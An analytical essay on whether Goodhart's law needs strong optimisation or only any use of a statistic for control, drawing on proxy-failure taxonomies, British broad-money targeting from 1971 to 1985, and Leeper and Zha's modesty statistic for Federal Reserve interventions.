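# Whether Goodhart failure requires extreme optimisation or only using a statistic for control

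## Two claims about when a measure fails

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being reliable once somebody uses it to control what it measures. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked on monetary policy at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985 and stated the idea for a conference in Australia in 1975. Writers on public administration now apply it to hospital waiting times and government spending figures, and machine learning researchers apply it to the scores they use to train models.

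Economists usually read Goodhart's law as a claim about any use of a statistic for control. Machine-learning researchers usually read it as a claim about strong optimisation, where a search or a training process pushes a score very high. Using a measure cautiously is safe if only strong optimisation does the damage, but it merely limits the loss if any use does.

### The wordings

The *goal* is what a decision-maker wants, which is often impossible to measure directly. The *proxy* is the quantity the decision-maker measures and uses instead, such as an exam grade in place of a student's knowledge. *Pressure* is how strongly choices depend on the proxy. A university puts much more pressure on grades if it admits applicants strictly in order of grade than if it uses grades only to choose between otherwise equal applicants.

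Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*). A regularity here is a relationship in past data, such as the one between the amount of money people hold and their incomes. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns relationships that are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions of the period that produced the data.

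The sentence mentions "pressure" without specifying an amount, and Goodhart's later retelling drops the word. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart writes that the regularity will collapse whenever a government "seeks to rely on" it for control, and *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker, 2018) gives the law in that form too. This is the clearest version of the any-use reading, though Goodhart calls it a "jocular footnote". He based it on an observation from 1972 to 1974, when estimated relationships between money and the economy went wrong in most developed countries, almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its indicator. That observation compares chosen measures with unchosen ones, but it doesn't show how heavily each central bank relied on its choice.

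The best-known wording came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was restating the law as it appears in Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996): "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's own illustration describes a gradual decline, although her wording suggests an all-or-nothing change. She writes that the more an upper-second degree becomes an expectation, the worse it distinguishes between individual students. The degree becomes less informative, even though the students may know as much as ever.

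*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) opens with a different kind of definition, in which failure occurs when people use a metric "to such an extent that further optimization is ineffective or harmful". On this definition, the metric helps at first, and the failure comes from optimising it for too long. The paper soon gives a second definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. This second definition is close to Goodhart's original and sets no threshold for how much optimisation is needed.

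The any-use claim is that at every level of pressure above zero, the proxy predicts the goal less well than it did at zero. The strong-optimisation claim is that more pressure improves the goal up to some level, and beyond that level more pressure leaves the goal unchanged or makes it worse. The claims concern different quantities, so both can be true of the same case. The any-use claim also sets no minimum size for the loss of information, so a loss that begins at once but stays tiny would satisfy it, though "collapse" suggests something larger.

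### Putting a number on pressure

Nobody can call pressure weak or strong without a unit, and the unit varies with the case. In a credit-scoring formula it can be the weight on one item of an applicant's data. Where somebody generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it can be the number of candidates. For a trained model the usual unit is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far a new probability distribution has moved from an old one. Machine-learning researchers call the rule or model that chooses outputs a *policy*, and the one from which optimisation starts the *base policy*. If the base policy gives outcome x the probability q(x), and the new policy gives it p(x), then

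KL = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. For each outcome, one takes the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes it, and then averages these logarithms according to how often the new policy produces each outcome. The natural logarithm gives the unit its name, the nat.

If the base policy is a fair coin and optimisation turns it into one that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. A small shift produces very little divergence, about 0.02 nats for a coin that lands heads six times in ten, compared with 0.69 for one that always lands heads.

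The number measures only distance. A coin that lands heads one time in ten is also 0.37 nats from a fair one, whichever side its owner wanted. Distances also add up over independent choices, so ten such coins are 3.7 nats from ten fair ones. A distance that is large for a model making a single choice may be small for one that writes a long answer word by word.

### Four outcomes that share one name

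People speak of a measure failing when any of four things has happened:

- **Lost informativeness.** The proxy predicts the goal less well in the data produced while the proxy is in use.
- **Overstatement.** The proxy promises a higher level of the goal than the decision-maker gets.
- **A plateau.** Further pressure on the proxy gains nothing.
- **Harm.** The goal ends below where it started. More strictly, it ends below the level it would have reached had nobody used the proxy, which is the same thing only if nothing else has changed in the meantime.

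An invented example shows how much the two claims can differ. A health authority runs four clinics and wants as many patients as possible to have their blood pressure under control. It can't measure that quickly, so it measures the share of patients whose blood pressure the clinic has read this year. At the start, the clinics read 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of their patients, and a later survey finds that 35, 45, 55 and 65 per cent have their blood pressure under control. Adding 20 percentage points to half the reading rate predicts the control rate exactly at all four clinics.

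The authority now pays clinics £2 for each patient read. All four reach 90 per cent. Some of the extra readings reveal patients who need treatment, and control moves to 50, 55, 62 and 65 per cent. No clinic is worse off, and the average has risen from 50 to 58. But the reading rate, now identical everywhere, no longer distinguishes a good clinic from a poor one. Its informativeness has gone from perfect to nil with no harm at all. Suppose the authority then raises the payment further:

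| Payment per patient read | Average reading rate | Control predicted by the old rule | Actual average control |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| £2 | 90% | 65% | 58% |
| £5 | 98% | 69% | 58% |
| £20 | 100% | 70% | 46% |

Overstatement begins at £2, the plateau lies between £2 and £5, and harm appears only at £20, when nurses cancel treatment appointments to fit in the last readings. Critics would say the measure failed at the first payment if they looked at its informativeness, but not until the last if they looked at patients.

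Real spending figures show the same separation. Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* describes how departments move existing items into a favoured category when a government rewards them for spending in it. The figures from before and after the reward are then no longer comparable, even if spending itself has not changed.

Manheim and Garrabrant's phrase "ineffective or harmful" describes the effect of *further* optimisation, meaning the next step taken, which is easy to confuse with the overall effect. The machine-learning term *overoptimisation*, for the stage at which the proxy still rises while the goal falls, has the same ambiguity, since a goal can fall far from its peak and remain above its starting point. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, describes a factory whose managers push for a higher count of nails. If excessive perfectionism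 had left the factory making too few, the push helps at first and does damage only once production passes the best balance of quantity and quality.

Two mathematical papers distinguish a plateau from harm in their terms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call it the weak law when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and the strong law when it is harmful. "Weak" and "strong" describe the outcome, not the amount of optimisation. They prove that which law holds depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. A heavy-tailed gap, whose extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, favours the strong law. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier simplifying assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. They find that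 when both have light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis follows the correlation between goal and measure as optimisation approaches its limit, so it bears much more on the effects of unlimited optimisation than on those of a little.

### Four mechanisms, and whether they need strong pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant classify Goodhart effects by cause. In their basic model, a regulator can observe a metric M but not the goal G. The regulator sets a threshold c and permits only states of the world in which M is at least c. Raising c increases the optimisation pressure.

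*Regressional* Goodhart arises because the metric equals the goal plus random noise. A state with a high score probably has a high goal value and also, on average, lucky noise, so its goal value tends to be lower than the score suggests. This happens even under weak pressure. If goal and noise are normal and equally variable, half of any lead in the score is noise on average, whether the lead is small or large. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. The failure is mild, because although the regulator overestimates the goal, a higher threshold still selects for a higher expected goal in this model. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to Garrabrant's earlier list of the four types, objects that this does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition which includes it becomes very broad. The objection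 has some force, because Goodhart described a relationship that breaks, and here the relationship between metric and goal across all states stays the same.

*Extremal* Goodhart is the type whose definition involves strong optimisation pressure. States in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ from the ordinary states in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Sometimes the model is too simple. A straight line may fit the observed data well because the nonlinear terms are small there, but fit badly further out. Sometimes the relationship itself changes at a boundary, as when the wind becomes too strong for the instrument that measures it, or when the link between altitude and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. But "extreme" here means outside the range of the earlier data, so a regulator who starts near the boundary can cross it with only a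 little pressure.

In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's intervention changes the relationship between the metric and the goal. Suppose the goal affects an intermediate variable, which affects the metric. If the regulator fixes the intermediate variable, the metric becomes independent of the goal, whether the chosen value is moderate or extreme. A teacher who changes students' grades breaks the link more directly, and changing only some of them makes the grades less useful but not useless. Other cases depend on scale. Windmills placed using a model of wind speeds will slow the wind, and many windmills in one area can invalidate the model. The definition doesn't require strong pressure or imply harm. When a teacher drills general test-taking skills, scores on two tests will probably correlate less, but Manheim and Garrabrant note that the overall outcome need not be worse than if the teacher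 had done nothing.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. The agent may exploit a metric that the regulator already uses, and Manheim and Garrabrant construct a case in which "even weak selection" by the agent is enough to make the regulator's choices serve the agent's goals. Or the regulator may create the problem by rewarding the metric, as in the story, possibly a legend, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. This behaviour is usually called *gaming*, which means knowingly acting to raise the proxy without raising the goal. Gaming requires a motive as well as knowledge of the proxy, but the motive can be slight. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model of people who can alter their own data at a cost, any non-zero weight on an item leads to some manipulation of it.

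So three of the four mechanisms in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy can operate under light pressure, even though the paper opens with the strong-optimisation definition. Manheim and Garrabrant also hold that the importance of these effects depends on how much power somebody directs at the proxy. The two views are consistent if an effect can exist at low pressure but become serious only at high pressure. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between mechanisms.

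### What a case has to show

Both claims predict that a measure will fail under heavy use, so such a failure doesn't help us choose between them. Evidence from light use is more useful, and evidence from the same proxy under several levels of pressure is better still. The unit of pressure also has to be stated, because a regression weight can't be converted into nats.

The source of the response also matters. Borrowers who learn of a scoring rule can change their conduct the day it takes effect, however small its weight. A search through fixed options changes nobody's conduct, and fails only by finding options for which the proxy is wrong. A government's own actions can disturb a statistical relationship even if the public has never heard of the target. Each case therefore requires establishing who or what responds to the use of the proxy, how to measure the pressure, and which of the four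 outcomes appears at what pressure.

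## British broad money, 1971 to 1985

In 1974 the Bank of England published a test of its own equations for how much money people hold, and the equation for broad money had failed badly. Goodhart stated his law the following year. The equation's errors began in late 1971, just after the rules for banks changed and more than four years before any British government announced a target for money. This timing matters for deciding whether using money for control broke the relationship the equation described.

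### The equations and their promise

The Bank's economists worked mainly with two measures. M1 consisted of notes and coin held by the public, plus bank deposits that private customers could withdraw on demand. M3 added foreign currency deposits, time deposits (which customers agree to leave with a bank for a while) and certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for large fixed-term deposits). From the end of 1976 the government preferred sterling M3 (£M3), which excluded foreign currency deposits.

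Governments cared about the amount of money only as a proxy that might help them steer inflation and output.

Goodhart and Crockett argued in *The importance of money* (1970) that how far a central bank should rely on controlling the money supply depends on how stable people's demand for money is, which is a statistical question. People hold money because it is convenient, and they give up the return on other assets to do so. If they swap money for other financial assets easily and predictably, a change in the money supply will have a small but predictable effect on interest rates. If money and other assets are poor substitutes and the relationship varies, the effect will be powerful but erratic. Goodhart and Crockett also noted that the set of assets people accept as payment had changed and could change again.

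A demand-for-money equation puts numbers on that demand. The Bank's 1974 version assumes that people have a desired holding of money, which depends on real income Y, the price level P and the interest rate r on other assets. Each quarter they close a fixed fraction of the gap between what they hold and what they want to hold. If M is money this quarter and M₋₁ is money last quarter, then

ln M = b₀ + b₁ ln Y + b₂ ln P + b₃ ln(1 + r) + γ ln M₋₁.

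Because the variables are in logarithms, b₁ is the percentage by which money holdings rise within the quarter when real income rises by 1 per cent. In the Bank's equation for M3, b₁ was 0.162 and γ was 0.641. People therefore closed about 36 per cent of any gap in the first quarter and about 83 per cent within a year. A 1 per cent rise in real income eventually raised money holdings by 0.162 ÷ (1 − 0.641), or 0.45 per cent.

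A central bank that trusts a money demand equation can forecast income and prices, decide how much money it wants in the economy, and use the equation to set the interest rate at which the public will choose to hold that amount. According to Wood, in *The Monetary Policy Decision Process in the United Kingdom*, the British authorities first tried to control money this way and later gave it up. Price's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1972) had encouraged them. It estimated separate equations for companies and households, and concluded that such equations explained past movements well enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

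Estimates of how the demand for M3 responded to income varied widely. Hacche (1974), in a later Bank paper also called *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, compared the successive results. In Price's equations, a 1 per cent rise in real income eventually raised demand by about 1.8 or 2.5 per cent, depending on which interest rate they included. Hacche's figure was 0.45 per cent. Some of the difference came from revised data, and some from Hacche's decision to fix the long-run effect of prices at one for one instead of estimating it. But the relationship was never very firm if these changes in data and method could reduce its main coefficient by three-quarters or more.

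### The reforms of September 1971

During the 1960s the authorities restrained credit mainly by setting ceilings on bank lending. The big high-street banks, called clearing banks, also had a cartel. They all paid 2 percentage points below the Bank of England's official rate on deposit accounts, and they did not compete for the large "wholesale" deposits of companies and financial institutions. Less restricted banks took that business.

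In May 1971 the Bank published a consultative document, *Competition and Credit Control*, and its proposals took effect by September. The Bank abolished the lending ceilings, and the clearing banks gave up their agreement on interest rates. Every bank now had to hold certain reserve assets equal to 12½ per cent of its eligible deposits, a single rule that replaced the clearing banks' older cash and liquidity ratios. The authorities also formally withdrew their unconditional promise to support the market in government bonds, as Wood describes. The Governor said the aim was to allocate credit by price and to free banks from restraints that had made them inefficient.

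The clearing banks then began to bid for wholesale deposits and to issue certificates of deposit in their own names. Certificates held by the private sector outside the banks rose from about £420 million in September 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. These certificates counted towards M3 but not M1.

Some of the growth in M3 came from round-tripping. Banks were slow to raise their lending rates, so at times a large company could borrow from a bank, deposit the money at a higher rate, and keep the difference. This increased both loans and deposits without financing any spending. Hacche thought it had caused sharp short-term movements in M3 but probably no lasting change in its growth.

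### Hacche's forecasts

Hacche fitted equations to data from the last quarter of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters, up to the first quarter of 1974. Each forecast used actual income, prices and interest rates, and the previous quarter's actual money stock. This made the test fairly lenient, since an error in one quarter did not carry over into the next. Hacche counted an error as significant if it exceeded twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty if the equation still holds.

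The M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was significant. Its only overprediction, in the last quarter, was its smallest error. The equation for companies' holdings of M3 had a similar record, and in the third quarter of 1973 it was wrong by more than 11 per cent. For M1, only two of the ten errors were significant. The equation for households' holdings of M3 did well until early 1973 but then deteriorated, and by the final quarter its error was almost four times the standard error.

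Over the whole period, M1 grew by about 20 per cent, M3 by about 75 per cent, and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100 per cent. Anybody who used the old equation to infer income and interest rates from M3 would have been badly wrong, so M3 had lost informativeness in the sense used earlier.

Hacche considered that the equations might have been wrong from the start, but attributed their failure mainly to the reforms. Once banks paid competitive rates on large deposits, companies had a new reason to hold money, and the old equations did not include the interest rate on money itself. The errors were worst for the measures that contained the most wholesale deposits, which fits this explanation. Canada's experience fits it too, because a 1967 law abolished a similar banking cartel there and the money figures then behaved in much the same way.

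Hacche tested the explanation by extending the data to the end of 1972 and re-estimating the equations. Without any new variable, the coefficient on last quarter's money in the M3 equation rose above 1, which implies that money holdings would never settle down. Hacche then added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, set to zero before the reforms. Its coefficient was positive and significant, and the equation fitted better. The M3 forecasts for the next five quarters had only one significant error, this time an overprediction. The company equation also improved, though its forecasts had two.

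This supports the explanation but does not settle it. Hacche tried four versions of the new variable and chose one based on its results, and the variable covered only five quarters of the new system. The coefficients on income and on other interest rates also changed, so the new rate did not account for everything. A central bank could not have used the improved equation in September 1971, because nobody yet had data on how companies would respond.

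### How much control was there between 1971 and 1973?

To test the any-use reading of Goodhart's law here, we need to know how much the authorities were relying on M3 when the equation failed.

The British authorities did very little to control broad money in the early 1970s, though official interest in it was growing. *The U.K.'s Rocky Road to Stability* (Batini and Nelson, 2005) notes that the Bank of England later said it had adopted an aim of regulating money supply growth in 1971, and that the government had undisclosed internal targets from 1973. But the paper describes the authorities' overriding interest between 1971 and 1973 as stimulating the economy, and says they permitted money to grow rapidly. According to Hacche, they used the money figures as indicators and tried to influence the money stock through interest rates rather than control it directly.

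A natural way to measure the pressure on M3 would be how many points the authorities raised interest rates for each point of excess growth in it. No source gives this figure for these years, but it was probably close to zero. The failure was still large. If timing alone could show that using M3 for control caused the failure, this would be excellent evidence that a statistic can fail under even the lightest use.

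The light use of M3 does not seem to have caused the failure. Banks bid for deposits because the new rules let them, and companies accepted because the rates were good. Neither had any reason to care whether officials were watching M3, so they were not gaming it. The same reforms would probably have disrupted the equation even if the Bank had never calculated M3.

The change in policy is a better argument for the any-use reading than the dates are. Lending ceilings were in force for much of the period that produced the Bank's data. When the authorities dropped them and turned to interest rates, they adopted the kind of control that the equations seemed to make possible, but they also removed a condition under which the equations had held. This would be an example of the Lucas critique, which holds that people respond to a new policy in ways that make equations estimated under the old one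 unreliable. On this view, relying on the equations did break the regularity, but that reliance was a switch from one system to another and had no meaningful degree of strength.

This reading of the episode is reasonable, but the Governor justified the reforms on grounds of competition and efficiency, and Canada's similar reforms had similar effects. A government that wanted only more competitive banks, and had no interest in using money as a guide, could have caused the same equation to fail.

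A rival account gives the government's policy a more direct role. Artis and Lewis argued in 1974 that the demand for money had not shifted. They thought there was more money in 1972 and 1973 than people wanted to hold, so economists could not infer demand from the figures. Hacche replied that such an excess should have appeared in M1, and in households' holdings of M3 during 1972, but it did not. Hacche also asked how the excess could have arisen when the authorities worked through interest rates and left the public to choose how much money to hold. The first objection is more persuasive because it rests on the figures.

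### Published targets and the "corset"

In December 1973, with M3 growing fast, the Bank of England introduced the Supplementary Special Deposits scheme, soon nicknamed "the corset". It penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate by requiring them to lodge extra reserves at the Bank. The government wanted to slow the growth of M3 without raising interest rates, as Batini and Nelson explain.

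Banks and their customers gamed M3 by creating deposit substitutes that did not count towards it. This gaming was unusual because the authorities wanted a low figure instead of a high one. The measured total grew more slowly, but companies and households could still obtain much the same finance. Batini and Nelson conclude that while the corset was in force, or while banks expected its return, £M3 was a much less reliable guide than the monetary base, which is mostly notes and coin.

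The corset also shows why a small penalty can distort a figure. A bank loses little by relabelling a deposit, so it has a reason to do so once the penalty exceeds the cost of the paperwork, regardless of how heavily the government relies on the total.

The government began publishing monetary targets during the currency crisis of 1976. In July the Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced that M3 should grow by about 12 per cent over the financial year. In December, as Britain negotiated a loan from the International Monetary Fund, he gave a range of 9 to 13 per cent for £M3. The same range applied in 1977–78, followed by 8 to 12 per cent in 1978–79. Healey later wrote that he had published the targets largely to placate the financial markets.

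Wood lists the Bank's earlier findings of stable money demand among the reasons for adopting targets. But Hotson (2010), who joined the Bank as a junior economist in 1978, recalls in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that the targets never rested on an equation. According to an internal note of 1977, no obvious simple equation for M3 could be found. Officials instead forecast £M3 by adding up its sources: government borrowing, minus sales of government debt to the public, plus bank lending and flows from abroad. A target for £M3 was useful because it restrained government borrowing and strengthened the case for raising interest rates.

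Even in the years of formal targets, officials had no rule linking the size of a miss to the size of the response. After an overshoot, they had to raise interest rates, take some other step, or give the markets a convincing reason for doing nothing. The targets did affect decisions. In late 1977, for example, when foreign money was flowing into Britain, the government let the pound rise rather than keep buying foreign currency and allow £M3 to grow faster. But nobody can say how large an interest rate rise each percentage point of excess money growth called for, so the pressure from the targets had no stated size.

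### The Medium-Term Financial Strategy

The Conservative government elected in 1979 relied on £M3 more openly. It raised the Bank's lending rate from 12 to 14 per cent in June and to a record 17 per cent in November, partly to choke off the growth of money. In March 1980 the new Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, announced the Medium-Term Financial Strategy, which set a path of falling ranges for £M3 over four years. Hotson and Wood report these targets and results:

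| Year | Range planned in 1980 | Range in force | Actual growth of £M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | 7–11% | 18.5% (year to early 1981) |
| 1981–82 | 6–10% | 6–10% | 15% |
| 1982–83 | 5–9% | 8–12% | within 8–12% |

The one success came in 1983–84, after Howe had raised the range from the planned 4–8 per cent to 7–11 per cent.

One cause of the first overshoot was the end of the corset. The government abolished its controls on moving money abroad in October 1979, which let banks avoid the corset by doing business offshore, and it dropped the corset in mid-1980. Business that had gone elsewhere returned to the banks' books, and annual growth of £M3 rose to around 20 per cent. Other economists pointed to tax cuts, borrowing by companies in distress, and the effect of a strong pound on household wealth. Batini and Nelson object that these would explain why some kinds of deposit or loan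 grew faster than others, but not why the total grew faster. They do not estimate how much of the rise came from returning business.

The monetary figures were now hard to interpret. In the year to early 1981 M1 grew by only 5.8 per cent and notes and coin by 7.2 per cent. Retail price inflation fell from 22 per cent in May 1980 to 13 per cent in January 1981, and the economy was in recession. Hotson reports that Gordon Richardson, the Governor of the Bank of England, compared £M3 to a garden thermometer that reads warm when there is frost on the ground. The government acted as if it agreed. It cut the lending rate by 1 percentage point in July 1980, 2 in November and 2 more in March 1981, although £M3 was far above its target range throughout.

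Strict targeting had therefore lasted less than a year. The largest recorded overshoot came as the government was reducing its reliance on £M3, so the case does not show failure worsening as pressure on the target increased. Successful control can explain a weak statistical link where a policy offsets every disturbance, but it cannot explain the weak link between £M3 and inflation, because the government did not manage to control £M3.

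£M3's loss of informativeness is well documented, but whether the target did harm is harder to decide, because that depends on what the government would have done without it. British industry lost competitiveness on an unprecedented scale as the pound rose, and Hotson reports that the economists Artis and Currie argued that steadying the exchange rate would have been a better way to steady prices. If £M3 exaggerated how loose policy was in 1979, it may have led the government to raise interest rates too far. But with inflation on its way to 22 per cent, a government that ignored £M3 would also have had strong reasons to raise them. Some officials came to believe that the shock had done good.

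£M3 overshot its target again in 1985. The government let interest rates fall because the pound was strong, and in October it suspended the target.

### Did the demand for money really become unstable?

A relationship can appear to break down because people's behaviour has changed or because the equation omitted a variable that changed. The econometricians David Hendry and Neil Ericsson, with several co-authors, defended the second explanation, arguing that a well-specified equation for money demand stayed stable through the later changes of regime.

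Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, found a similar result for £M3 itself. Taylor's equation, which covers 1964 to 1985, shows no sign of a break caused by Competition and Credit Control. It also forecasts well for the twenty quarters from 1981 to 1985, when the government's equations and targets were in trouble. The crucial addition was the interest rate on a new kind of high-interest cheque account. As with Hacche's remedy of 1974, people's behaviour looks much steadier once the equation includes the interest paid on money itself.

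If Taylor is right, people kept responding to interest rates in the same way while banks offered them new ones. In that case, the word "collapse" in Goodhart's sentence is too strong, and the claim that using broad money for control destroys every regularity around it is weaker.

In 1980 the Treasury assumed that the velocity of £M3, the ratio of national income to that measure of money, would rise by about 1.25 per cent a year. Its equation could not include the interest rate on accounts that banks had yet to invent. Batini and Nelson calculate that by 1986 velocity had departed from the assumed path by 15 per cent or more. An economist looking back could explain the departure, but £M3 was still a poor proxy at the time, because a Chancellor who had set interest rates by it would have gone wrong.

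Not all later studies find stable behaviour. In *Financial Innovations and the Interest Elasticity of Money Demand*, Hasan (2009) finds that innovation and deregulation after the 1980s made British money demand more sensitive to interest rates, though he notes that most research finds the opposite. Such a change would be in the response itself, so adding a new variable could not correct for it.

The history of M1 also gives reason to doubt that targeting was to blame. The equations for M1 had survived the 1971 reforms. Coghlan tested the relationship again in *A transactions demand for money* (1978), and Hotson recalls that it still looked reasonably stable. The Treasury refused to make M1 a target, and for several years it remained a secondary indicator. Yet its equations broke down too when banks began to pay interest on current accounts, and by 1982 a Bank economist had judged them useless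 for policy. M1 became one of several targets that year, but the interest payments that upset the equations were not a response to any target for M1.

In *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s* (1992), Goodhart called the failure of these equations notorious, "especially when the aggregate involved became the chosen target". But he blamed mainly financial innovation, driven by deregulation and competition, and to some extent economists who had exaggerated how reliable their first results were, though he thought it impossible to divide the blame accurately. This view is more cautious than a law under which reliance alone is enough to cause failure, and it fits the British record better. The reforms and the interest-bearing current accounts disrupted measures on which the authorities did not strongly rely, while the corset did damage because the authorities wanted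 a lower figure.

In *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?* (2007), Goodhart wrote that people had credited him, "without much justification", with undermining monetarism by pointing out that money demand would become unstable once governments targeted it. By then he was more worried that British governments, which had once treated broad money as the centre of economic policy, had come to pay it little or no attention. He had already argued in 1992 that this neglect went too far, because the collapse in the growth of credit and broad money around 1990 had correctly signalled a longer recession than standard models predicted. Broad money had become too unreliable to set policy by, but it could still help detect trouble that other figures did not show.

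## Federal Reserve policy changes and the model used to forecast them

Nobody could measure how much pressure Britain's targets put on £M3, but the economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha found a way to measure something similar for the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank. The Fed chooses policy using estimated links between interest rates, money, output and prices. Leeper and Zha asked how far the Fed can depart from its usual conduct before those estimates become unreliable. They were responding to the Lucas critique, which in its original form makes little allowance for small policy changes.

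### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticised the way economists compared government policies. They estimated equations for the past behaviour of consumers and firms, then used them to predict the results of a different policy. Lucas objected that people's best decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, so any change in policy will systematically change the equations.

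One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms expect every tax change to be permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions will switch it on and off, and a firm that expects to lose the credit next year has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and depreciation of 15 per cent. If the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, switching it on raises the capital that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit calculation implies. If the credit is frequent but always short-lived, the ratio is about 7. The size of the credit cancels out of both ratios, so the proportional error is the same for a small credit as for a large one.

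This resembles the any-use reading of Goodhart's law, but Lucas's argument requires a change in the government's rule, not just the use of a statistic. If a central bank had reacted to money growth in the same way for decades, the data would already reflect people's expectations of that reaction.

Lucas rejected the hope that equations would shift slowly enough for short-term forecasts to stay accurate. For example, a temporary tax surcharge changes spending habits at once if people know it is temporary. But Lucas accepted that people learn of an unannounced change only gradually and may at first mistake it for random variation.

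### Two hidden regimes

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, built a model of that gradual learning. They objected to treating a new policy as a surprise that the public had thought impossible and that will never happen again. In their model monetary policy switches at random between two regimes, and the public knows that it can. In each regime the growth of the money stock this month, g, depends on its growth last month, g₋₁, and on a random shock ε with a standard deviation of 1:

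- **Low-growth regime:** g = 0.0005 + 0.800 g₋₁ + 0.0015 ε
- **High-growth regime:** g = 0.0007 + 0.932 g₋₁ + 0.0015 ε

Money grows by about 3 per cent a year on average in the first regime and 13 per cent in the second. The low-growth regime lasts 30 years on average and the high-growth regime 10 years. The public knows both equations and sees money growth every month, but has to infer which regime is in force.

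The public updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a regime by how much more likely the latest figure is under that regime than under the other. Suppose the public is 98 per cent sure of the low-growth regime, and the Fed pushes money growth up by two-thirds of a standard deviation. That figure is about 1.2 times as likely under the high-growth regime, so the odds on that regime rise by the same factor but remain low. If the Fed does the same every month, it takes a little under a year and a half for the public to consider the high-growth regime more likely. After four years, the public gives the low-growth regime a probability of 4 per cent.

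The Fed's adviser can't model this learning, because the adviser's simpler linear model was estimated during the low-growth regime and assumes that the public will go on believing in that regime. Leeper and Zha call a deliberate series of shocks an intervention, and they split its effect in two. The *direct effect* is what the adviser's model forecasts, with beliefs about the regime held fixed. The *expectations-formation effect* is everything that happens because people revise those beliefs. Lucas warned about this second effect, which the adviser's forecast leaves out.

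### The modesty statistic

The adviser can't observe the missing part but can ask whether the direct effect is unusually large. Let C₀ be the immediate effect of a one-standard-deviation shock on output or prices, C₁ its effect a month later, and so on. The direct effect after K months adds up the chosen shocks, each multiplied by the C for its age. Leeper and Zha divide this sum by

√(C₀² + C₁² + … + C²ₖ₋₁),

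which is the standard deviation that the same sum would have if the shocks were ordinary random ones. The result is the modesty statistic. If nothing unusual is going on, it lies beyond 2 in either direction about one time in twenty. Leeper and Zha (2002), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, the working-paper version, called an intervention modest if the statistic was below 2 in size. The published definition is vaguer and requires only that it is "not close to 2".

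Under this formula, modest shocks can produce a large statistic if they persist in the same direction. If every shock had the same lasting effect, C would cancel out and the statistic would be the sum of the shocks divided by √K. A shock of at least two-thirds of a standard deviation occurs in about half of all months. But 48 months of shocks that size in the same direction add up to 32, and 32 ÷ √48 is 4.6. The full model gives 4.53 for the price level.

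Leeper and Zha compared this slow push with a burst of the same total size and with a slow push half as strong. The table shows the results after four years, in standard deviations of the direct effect.

| Monthly shocks | Modesty statistic, prices | Modesty statistic, output | Effect of revised beliefs, prices | Effect of revised beliefs, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for 48 months | 4.53 | 3.45 | 0.86 | −3.50 |
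| 8 for 4 months, then none | 5.34 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| 1/3 for 48 months | 2.07 | 1.61 | 0.16 | −0.63 |

The adviser's linear model forecasts a large rise in output under the slow push, but the public's revised beliefs lower output by nearly 4 per cent, leaving a total effect close to zero. The monthly shocks in the burst are 12 times as strong, and the public quickly becomes almost certain that the regime has changed. When the shocks stop, the public returns to its earlier belief, and after four years the forecast is nearly right.

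This result depends on how far ahead the Fed looks. In the first months of the large, brief intervention, revised beliefs move prices about as much as the direct effect does, so the intervention would badly damage the forecasts of a central bank that cared only about the next quarter.

The statistic also gives false alarms. It is 5.34 for prices after the burst, although revised beliefs hardly affect prices. Leeper and Zha say a high value is necessary but not sufficient for serious trouble. But serious trouble can occur without a high value if the public doesn't start out confident in the regime the adviser assumes. In one example in the working paper, the public begins 98 per cent sure of the high-growth regime, perhaps because of an earlier slow push, and the Fed then applies shocks of only 0.2 for 48 months. The statistic stays below 1.5, but revised beliefs move output by about 2 standard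 deviations. Leeper and Zha consider this situation unusual, and suggest looking for it by checking whether past shocks would have shifted beliefs.

### Size, persistence and a single scale

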